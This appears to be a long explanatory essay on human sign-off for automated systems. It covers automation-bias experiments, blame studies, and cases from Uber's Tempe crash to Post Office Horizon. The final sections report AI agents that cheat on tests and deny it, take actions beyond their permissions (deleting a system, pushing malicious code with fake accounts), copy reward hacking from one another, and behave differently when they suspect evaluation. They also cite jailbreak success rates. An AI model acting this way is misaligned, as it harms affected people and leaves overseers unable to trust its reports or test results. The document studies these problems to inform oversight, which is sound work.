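By 2019 Wilkins had found only two published experiments on accountability in people who work with automation. One was the flight study. The other, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), gave 52 students a simulated combat search with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability improved performance there too.

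Wilkins then had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how much people shared and what each side scored, but it didn't significantly change the team's combined score. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes an experiment of the same size and design, also reports that accountable people took more time.

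### People overseeing AI

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep the discretion to override it, and others demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Green concluded that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. Officials often accept bad advice and override good advice, and their corrections can introduce new biases. The policies therefore made it easier to adopt flawed tools, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

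Green proposed that an agency should have to give evidence that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. By that standard, the retailer couldn't count a colleague's review of refunds above £100 as a control until someone had checked how many wrong refunds the colleague caught.

As AI agents make fewer errors, each one can become harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in simulated images of luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Misses still fell as a share of all images, from 3.5% to 0.3%, because there were far fewer tools to miss. But a company that tested its reviewers while its agent made many errors would overestimate the share they catch once errors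 are rare.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans along with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but about 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

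A randomised trial in 2025 found a smaller but similar effect with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Doctors with sound suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered ones averaged 73.3%. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have scored higher without it. It also didn't vary whether they had to answer for their diagnoses.

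Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In an experiment run soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. If people defer to human advice in the same way, the manager should be just as careful about a contractor who assures her that the payment limits work.

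People also seem to stop approving each step an agent takes once they are used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention and may have learned when it needs watching. The figures reflect users' own choices rather than an experiment, and a programmer who can undo a change has less to fear than someone who approves payments.

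Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that having the AI explain itself, a popular remedy, helps only when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a real incentive to look closely. The article adds that time pressure and productivity targets push people towards routine acceptance. That fits the flight study, in which accountability for speed didn't reduce errors.

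### An experiment on approving a deployment

In all of these experiments, people judged one case at a time, and their judgments could be checked against a right answer, such as a gauge in the red zone or a known diagnosis. A deployment signer decides once about thousands of cases that haven't happened yet. She has to work out what to look for, decide when she has looked enough, and perhaps tell her boss that the launch must wait. Someone who catches more bad refunds when she expects to be interviewed about her decisions won't necessarily think to ask whether the payment system has an hourly limit.

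In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a good standard for experiments on sign-off. Such an experiment should let people approve an agent, then run the agent and record what happens, as well as measuring how many boxes people tick or how long they spend reading.

Researchers could recruit people who manage customer service and give each of them two simulated refund agents to review over an afternoon. One agent would be sound and the other would have a planted fault, such as a missing hourly limit, or a login that can change records when it should only read them. Participants could read the logs, run test conversations, try to break the payment cap, ask for changes, postpone the launch or refuse. Everyone would earn a small sum for launching on time, so that refusing would cost something.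 The researchers would also assign each person at random to one of five groups:

| What participants sign | What costs them a large bonus |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| "Approved for use" | Nothing |
| "Approved for use" | Serious harm by an agent they approved |
| Specific statements about limits and tests, which they may correct first | Nothing |
| The same specific statements | Signing a statement that is false |

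Comparing people who sign "Approved for use" without a penalty to people who sign nothing would show the effect of a signature alone. Giving some people the specific statements without a penalty would separate the effect of the specific wording from the effect of the threat of a penalty.

After the reviews, the researchers would run every approved agent on the same 10,000 simulated complaints and add up its wrong payments and the valid claims it refused. They would also count how often people rejected the sound agent, because otherwise a rule that made people reject every agent would appear to succeed.

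If half of the managers who sign nothing approve the faulty agent, and requiring a signature cuts that to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 managers per group, or nearly 2,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could test the effect of pressure by telling some participants that their boss has already promised customers the launch date.

Losing a bonus in an experiment is much milder than losing a job, and people who know researchers are watching may search harder than they would on a busy workday. A company could get more realistic evidence by testing its own signers. Airport security systems already insert fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. The retailer could give its manager a test copy of the refund agent with the hourly limit switched off, along with the usual form, and see whether she signs.

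## Who is blamed when an automated system fails

The retailer could learn from a test like that how carefully its manager checks an agent. After a real failure, customers, reporters, her boss and perhaps a jury would decide how much to blame her, and few of them would know what she had checked. Elish's account of moral crumple zones suggests they would blame her too much and the technology too little. Psychologists have tested versions of this prediction with invented accidents, and only some of the results support it.

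### Blame in invented accidents

For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who watches and can take over, and either may be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

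People also blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human. On a scale from 0 to 100, a machine that drove towards the pedestrian got about 68 points if the second driver was another machine, but 57 if it was a human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported an average of 73 for the human who failed to step in.

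That is close to what Elish describes, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In the first two studies, people blamed the human about 17 points out of 100 more than the machine. The gap was 11 points among 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper article. When a polling company repeated the newspaper study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was under 3 points, which is very small. This sample is the best guide to public opinion.

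People also seem to give some blame to anyone the question mentions. In the earlier version's figures, the passenger got 33 points when a fully automated car failed to swerve, and the car or its manufacturer got 36 when a human driver failed to swerve in an ordinary car.

The human may attract more blame when nobody can tell who made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people. They described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants gave a human whose teammate was an AI between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, than a human whose teammate was another human. They did so even when they imagined being the human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as tightly constrained,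 so they assume the person working with it made the real choice. The researchers didn't publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so I want to see someone repeat the result.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) found the opposite for an AI agent that picks its own methods, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In one story, a user asks an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants gave the agent 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user had told the agent to hack the accounts, the user got 87 and the agent 47. In another version, a developer had skipped the safety tests and the user left the agent unsupervised. Adding the developer led participants to rate the user less harshly but hardly changed their ratings of the agent.

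These results fit together fairly well. People blame the human more when the human also made a mistake or when it is unclear who did, and they blame the machine more when only the machine did something wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the earlier evidence as mixed and heavily dependent on context. If the refund agent emails a customer's employer, the retailer's manager could therefore expect some sympathy because she gave the agent a harmless goal, but less if people heard that she had never asked about an hourly limit.

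Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they think it has something like a mind, and warned that this could make it a convenient scapegoat. A retailer that makes its agent seem human, with a first name and a friendly manner, might then escape some of the anger when the agent fails.

An AI can't pay damages, so a court has to assign its share of the blame to somebody else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied where that share goes. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented lawsuits, including one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally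 be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

Before the instruction, one juror put 10% of the blame on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Afterwards, the juror put 25% on the victim, 30% on the company and 45% on the user. The company's share fell even though its AI could no longer be blamed. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. The user and the victim would get some of it even if everyone's share grew in proportion. Allowing for that, the figure is 27%.

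The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the instruction, so some of these jurors may just have changed their minds. It also treated the company as one party. The results suggest that customers might bear some of the blame for the refund agent, but they don't show how a jury or a boss would divide the company's share between the manager and everyone else who worked on the agent.

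### Overruling a machine and having no choice

A person can be blamed more for an error if they ignored a machine's warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged an invented malpractice case. In one version, a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain. For the same error, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleeding, compared with about 56% if there was no AI.

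The researchers found that participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, and also when the radiologist had looked more carefully. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning, while 53% faulted one who had read it both before and after the warning.

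This should encourage signers who take their checks seriously, since many people gave credit for a better process even though the patient suffered the same harm. It also gives signers a reason to obey every warning. Suppose the retailer's manager uses a testing tool that flags fifty possible faults in the refund agent. If she judges them all harmless and is right about 49, a lawyer will first ask about the warning she was wrong to dismiss. Her safest course is to delay the launch until the contractor has dealt with all fifty, even if customers would be better off with faster refunds.

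In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible the people in charge feel. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had blocked two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. The researchers made the drone crash on the last flight whatever participants chose.

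Participants who had only one action left felt less responsible for that crash than everyone else. They could still accept or reject the remaining action, roughly the choice a sign-off form offers, but rejected it only about 3% of the time. They also made better decisions on the earlier flights, because the AI never blocked the right action. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

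A company could use that last result to make its signers feel responsible without giving them any real power, for example by letting the manager choose between launching on Monday and launching on Tuesday. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that it would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible because they were given one. Their experiment measured only what the overseers felt, so it doesn't show whether other people would blame overseers less if they had no choice.

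None of these experiments included a person who had approved a system weeks earlier and was somewhere else when it failed. Real cases are less controlled, but they show who lost a job, a licence or their freedom. In the next five cases, a driver supervised a car, a pilot informed a regulator, shopkeepers signed accounts, doctors approved refusals to pay, and engineers now approve changes to software.

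### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe,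 and relied on Vasquez to intervene.

The driver was looking down. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control screen, but according to records, her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had driven this route 73 times in automated mode and knew what her job was. In a test a few days later, a police officer in the same car could see a person near the spot from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in nearly ten seconds at 45 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

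Uber had made inattention likely and dangerous. It had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager. Its system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the rest.

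The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the driver and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. A county prosecutor had already decided not to charge Uber. The company soon settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

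After the fatal crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while the car drove itself. It could have done all of this beforehand. Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road, but the people who decided that one unsupervised person would be enough had far more time to think than she did.

### The Boeing pilot

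Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Part of his job was to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the new model differed from older ones, so the agency could decide what training pilots needed. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. In March 2016 Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He understood MCAS to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers were extending it to low speeds, but his lawyers later said nobody had told him.

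That November he learned in a simulator that MCAS could operate at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then deliberately kept the change from the FAA, whose training report of July 2017 didn't mention MCAS. The company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

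Forkner couldn't redesign MCAS or ground the plane, but he could write to the FAA, and he had about eight months to do so before the agency published its report. The case against him was therefore about what he told the regulator, not how the software behaved. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him, that his message was about a faulty simulator, and that the government had made him a scapegoat. The acquittal doesn't settle whether he should have told the FAA more.

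He is the only person to have stood trial in the United States over the crashes. Boeing had avoided a trial in January 2021 by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers. Its chief executive lost his job and later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors. Engineers changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down, and the FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020.

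### The subpostmasters

Subpostmasters run local post offices in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office made them do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as debts that the subpostmasters had to repay, and it often prosecuted those who couldn't. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

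A subpostmaster could see that her cash didn't match the figure on the screen, but she couldn't find out why because she didn't have the underlying data. Fujitsu's staff could also change her branch's records remotely without her knowledge. The helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such problems. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions to correct a shortfall of about £2,000, and the shortfall doubled.

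She couldn't refuse to sign, either. A branch had to declare its accounts before it could begin the next trading period, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. Some subpostmasters made up the difference with their savings. Others, including Hamilton, declared money they didn't have, and prosecutors charged them with false accounting. Subpostmasters had weeks to look for the error each time, but the time was useless without access to the data.

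English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence. Only in 2019 did a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters establish that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Later versions were more reliable, but the Post Office kept prosecuting people for years after it had reason to doubt the system. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. In July 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By then no court had convicted anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu over it.

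### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A program called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If there was no match, the program passed the claim to one of the company's doctors to reject. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to reject fifty claims at a time.

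In many states, insurers must have a doctor review a claim before they reject it on medical grounds. The doctors' signatures made it look as if they had. Unlike a subpostmaster, a doctor could have opened a patient's file and seen whether the test made sense. But a doctor who did that for every claim might not have kept the job. In 2024 another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, told ProPublica that managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly, although she reviewed a different kind of case.

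Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it covered mostly cheap, routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. But patients could still get a bill, and Cigna estimated in its own documents that only about 5% would appeal. Patients sued the company, while the doctors who signed appear to have faced no discipline. This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the doctors signed decisions they hadn't examined and the consequences fell on patients and, to some extent, on Cigna.

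### Amazon's senior engineers

In December 2025 an AWS service went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete part of the system and rebuild it. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. On 5 March Amazon's shopping site also failed for several hours after someone released faulty code.

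The Financial Times then reported that an internal briefing had listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a run of incidents, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

Both sides may be describing the same events accurately. If an agent uses a permission it should never have had, one person can blame the agent and another whoever gave it the permission. But a company that sells AI coding tools has an obvious reason to prefer the second description, which also places the fault with an employee.

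The senior engineers are in a fairly good position to prevent failures because they can read the proposed change, run it on a test system and send it back. How well this works will depend on the number and length of the changes they get. An engineer who can properly check 200 lines an hour would need a full working week for a change of 8,000 lines, which an AI agent might write in an afternoon. If Amazon doesn't give its senior engineers that time, their approvals could become as quick as those of Cigna's doctors, and the company would have a specific engineer to blame for the next outage.

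### Blame with and without control

| Signer or supervisor | What the person could know | Power to refuse or stop | Time | Who else paid | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver | That she had to watch the road | She could brake or steer | Up to about ten seconds | Uber settled with the family | A second employee, live monitoring and Volvo's braking |
| Boeing's technical pilot | From November 2016, that MCAS worked at low speed | He could tell the FAA but not change the plane | About eight months | Boeing paid $2.5 billion; its chief executive paid $1 million | MCAS now compares two sensors |
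| Subpostmasters | That the figures didn't match, but not why | Almost none | Weeks, without the data they needed | No staff of the Post Office or Fujitsu convicted by July 2025 | More reliable versions of Horizon |
| Cigna's doctors | Whatever was in the patient's file | They could open the file, perhaps at some risk to their jobs | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | Patients sued Cigna | Cigna defended the process |
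| Amazon's senior engineers | What a change does, if they have time to read it | They can reject it | Depends on their workload | No engineer publicly blamed | Their approval is itself the change |

Only the subpostmasters clearly took the blame without having control. An honest and competent person in their position could not have found the fault, and many of them asked for help repeatedly. Vasquez was at fault for a real lapse, but it was unfair that she alone got a criminal sentence. Forkner controlled only what he told the FAA, and the jury wasn't convinced that he had misused that control. Cigna's doctors could have avoided their lapse simply by reading the claims, and the system seems to have worked as the company wanted because they didn't read them.

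Blame doesn't follow control very closely. Power within the organisation seems to matter at least as much. The subpostmasters and Vasquez were the least powerful people in the table, and the only ones convicted. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they give a customer-service manager more reason to worry than a chief executive.

Most of the evidence also tends to be about the person nearest the machine. Uber had video of where Vasquez was looking in the seconds before the crash, but not of the managers deciding to take her colleague out of the car. Horizon produced precise figures for what each subpostmaster supposedly owed, while reports of its bugs stayed with Fujitsu and the Post Office. The retailer will have the manager's signature, but unless she keeps the email, it may have no record of who told her that Monday's launch couldn't be moved.

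### The cases nobody hears about

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often sign-off works. Three Mile Island, Flight 447, the Hyatt walkways and Knight Capital are well known because something went badly wrong and somebody was blamed. If a manager finds that her agent has no hourly limit and postpones the launch for a week, newspapers don't report it because there is no accident.

Suppose 1,000 managers each review an agent. Sixty find a serious fault and get it fixed, and ten others approve agents that later cause serious harm. The managers have caught six serious faults for every accident they let through, but someone who collected news stories would find only the ten signers who failed, and might conclude that signatures are useless. The same ten stories would appear if none of the 1,000 had caught anything, so nobody could tell from the stories alone whether sign-off works.

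Unfair blame can also go unrecorded. A company can dismiss a manager after a failure and pay her to keep quiet, and outsiders will never learn whether she could have prevented it. Even the subpostmasters, with hundreds of public convictions, took about twenty years to prove that the software was at fault. Careless signatures are even harder to notice. Without the internal records and the former employees who spoke to reporters, Cigna's 300,000 rejections would have looked like ordinary medical reviews. Because successes, quiet dismissals and careless approvals are missing from the public record, nobody can say whether the known cases make sign-off look worse or better than it is.

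Companies could collect much better evidence themselves. Amazon, for example, could record which AI-assisted changes its senior engineers reject and whether the faults they cite are real. It could also have a second engineer recheck a random sample of approved changes without knowing who approved them. If the second engineer kept finding faults, Amazon would know before the next outage that the approvals weren't working.

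## What a signer can verify about an agent

Amazon can recheck its senior engineers' approvals because they concern code that already exists. The retailer's manager has to sign before the refund agent answers any customers, so she can rely only on tests. Even if the agent handled 300 test conversations, drawn at random from last year's complaints, without a mistake, she still wouldn't know exactly how often it could go wrong.

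### What 300 clean tests can show

Let *p* be the share of conversations that the agent gets wrong. If one conversation has no effect on the next, the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manager wants to know how high *p* could be without making her clean run very surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line where such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

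Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but an agent that got 1% of conversations wrong would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At 2,000 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 wrong refunds daily.

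| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds this allows | Time for a person to check the tests, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every fifty days | 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years |

One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the contractor then fixes the fault, the manager needs to test the agent on 300 new conversations, because the fix may work only for the conversation that failed.

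A 1% failure rate may be acceptable. Twenty wrong refunds a day, at £30 each, cost £600, and the staff who used to read the claims made mistakes too. But the signer can't honestly sign a statement that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100,000 claims wrong, because nobody has run nearly enough tests to support it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The most critical systems on an airliner are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. They also showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a while without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. By similar reasoning, the manager should give the agent about an even chance of getting its first 300 real refunds right, which is less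 than four hours of work. The chance of a whole day without an error is about 13%. She may have good reasons to expect better, but her extra confidence would come from those reasons, not from the tests.

### What breaks the bound

The 1% figure holds only if the tests resemble the agent's work. If only ten of the 300 conversations are about goods that arrived broken and the rest are about clothes that didn't fit, the agent could still be getting a quarter of the broken-goods claims wrong. An agent tested on old complaints can also pass by using information it wouldn't have in real use, which NIST calls "solution contamination". If last year's order records still show which refunds the staff approved, the agent can copy those decisions.

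Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did better in real work. An error in this direction won't hurt customers, but it could lead the manager to turn down a good agent.

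The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. A fault in the warehouse's scanners could make the agent misjudge every claim on the same morning. An agent that gets 20 refunds wrong every day has the same 1% failure rate as one that gets all 2,000 wrong on one day in a hundred, but 300 tests of the second agent on an ordinary day would find no failures.

Agents that share information can copy one another's errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If the retailer runs fifty copies of its agent and lets them read each other's notes,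 one bad refund could lead the rest to make the same mistake, and tests of a single copy wouldn't show this.

Fraudsters choose their messages to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so a random sample of complaints is a poor guide to how it will handle those messages. The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate was 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts are independent, someone who tries fifty wordings has a 14% chance of getting past the most resistant model at least once, and a 76% chance with a model that has the average rate.

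The contests don't involve refunds, and few customers are as determined as the contestants. But a second AI that checks the agent's decisions may help less than the manager expects, because the same attack could fool both. Zou (2025) reported in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

When the model behind an agent is updated, the signer has to start counting clean tests again from zero. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable the same task, which offered a tempting shortcut. Version 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. The model behaved better after this update, but the signer can't assume that it will after the next one.

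### Agents that recognise tests

More testing doesn't help if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, because passing results then show only how it behaves when it suspects one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

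A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. In Anthropic's audits, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

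In peralice's experiment with Claude Fable, version 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Version 5.1 hardly changed. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference unless it was also told what the test measured. These results may be compatible, since peralice's line also said what the benchmark measured.

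Experts disagree about how to interpret good behaviour in tests. After Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in one of AISI's tests, newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved through better training or recognised the test.

A customer-service manager can't settle that question, but she can make her tests harder to recognise. For a week before the launch, the agent could work on live complaints while staff make the real decisions. The messages would be exactly like those it will handle after launch, and she could compare its decisions with the staff's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a similar method, simulated deployment, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains their limitations.

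### Choosing between models

Tests can help a company choose an agent even if they can't guarantee how it will behave. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A refund agent might cheat by marking a complaint as resolved without reading it, especially if the company scores the agent on how many complaints it closes.

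A gap of that size is a good reason to prefer one model, even if none of the scenarios resembles the retailer's work. Small gaps are much weaker evidence. An agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and in none of the other 24 scores 4%, so a difference of three percentage points could come from a single scenario.

The percentages also depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% on a benchmark that peralice's group was building. The manager could use such results to draw up a shortlist and then run those models through the same 300 conversations, but she shouldn't write 4.1% on her form as the chance that her agent will cheat.

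The signer also cannot rely on the agent to tell her whether it cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five models on security tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most of them denied it.

### Limits outside the agent

The manager could tell the agent never to pay a doubtful claim. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how well instructions like this work by giving 22 models a set of security puzzles. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without such instructions, and 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four of the models cheated more when told not to.

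A limit in the payment system, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. AISI adopted this principle after an incident in its own tests, in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle and internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody came to harm, but AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after it had restricted internet access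 and begun monitoring tests as they ran.

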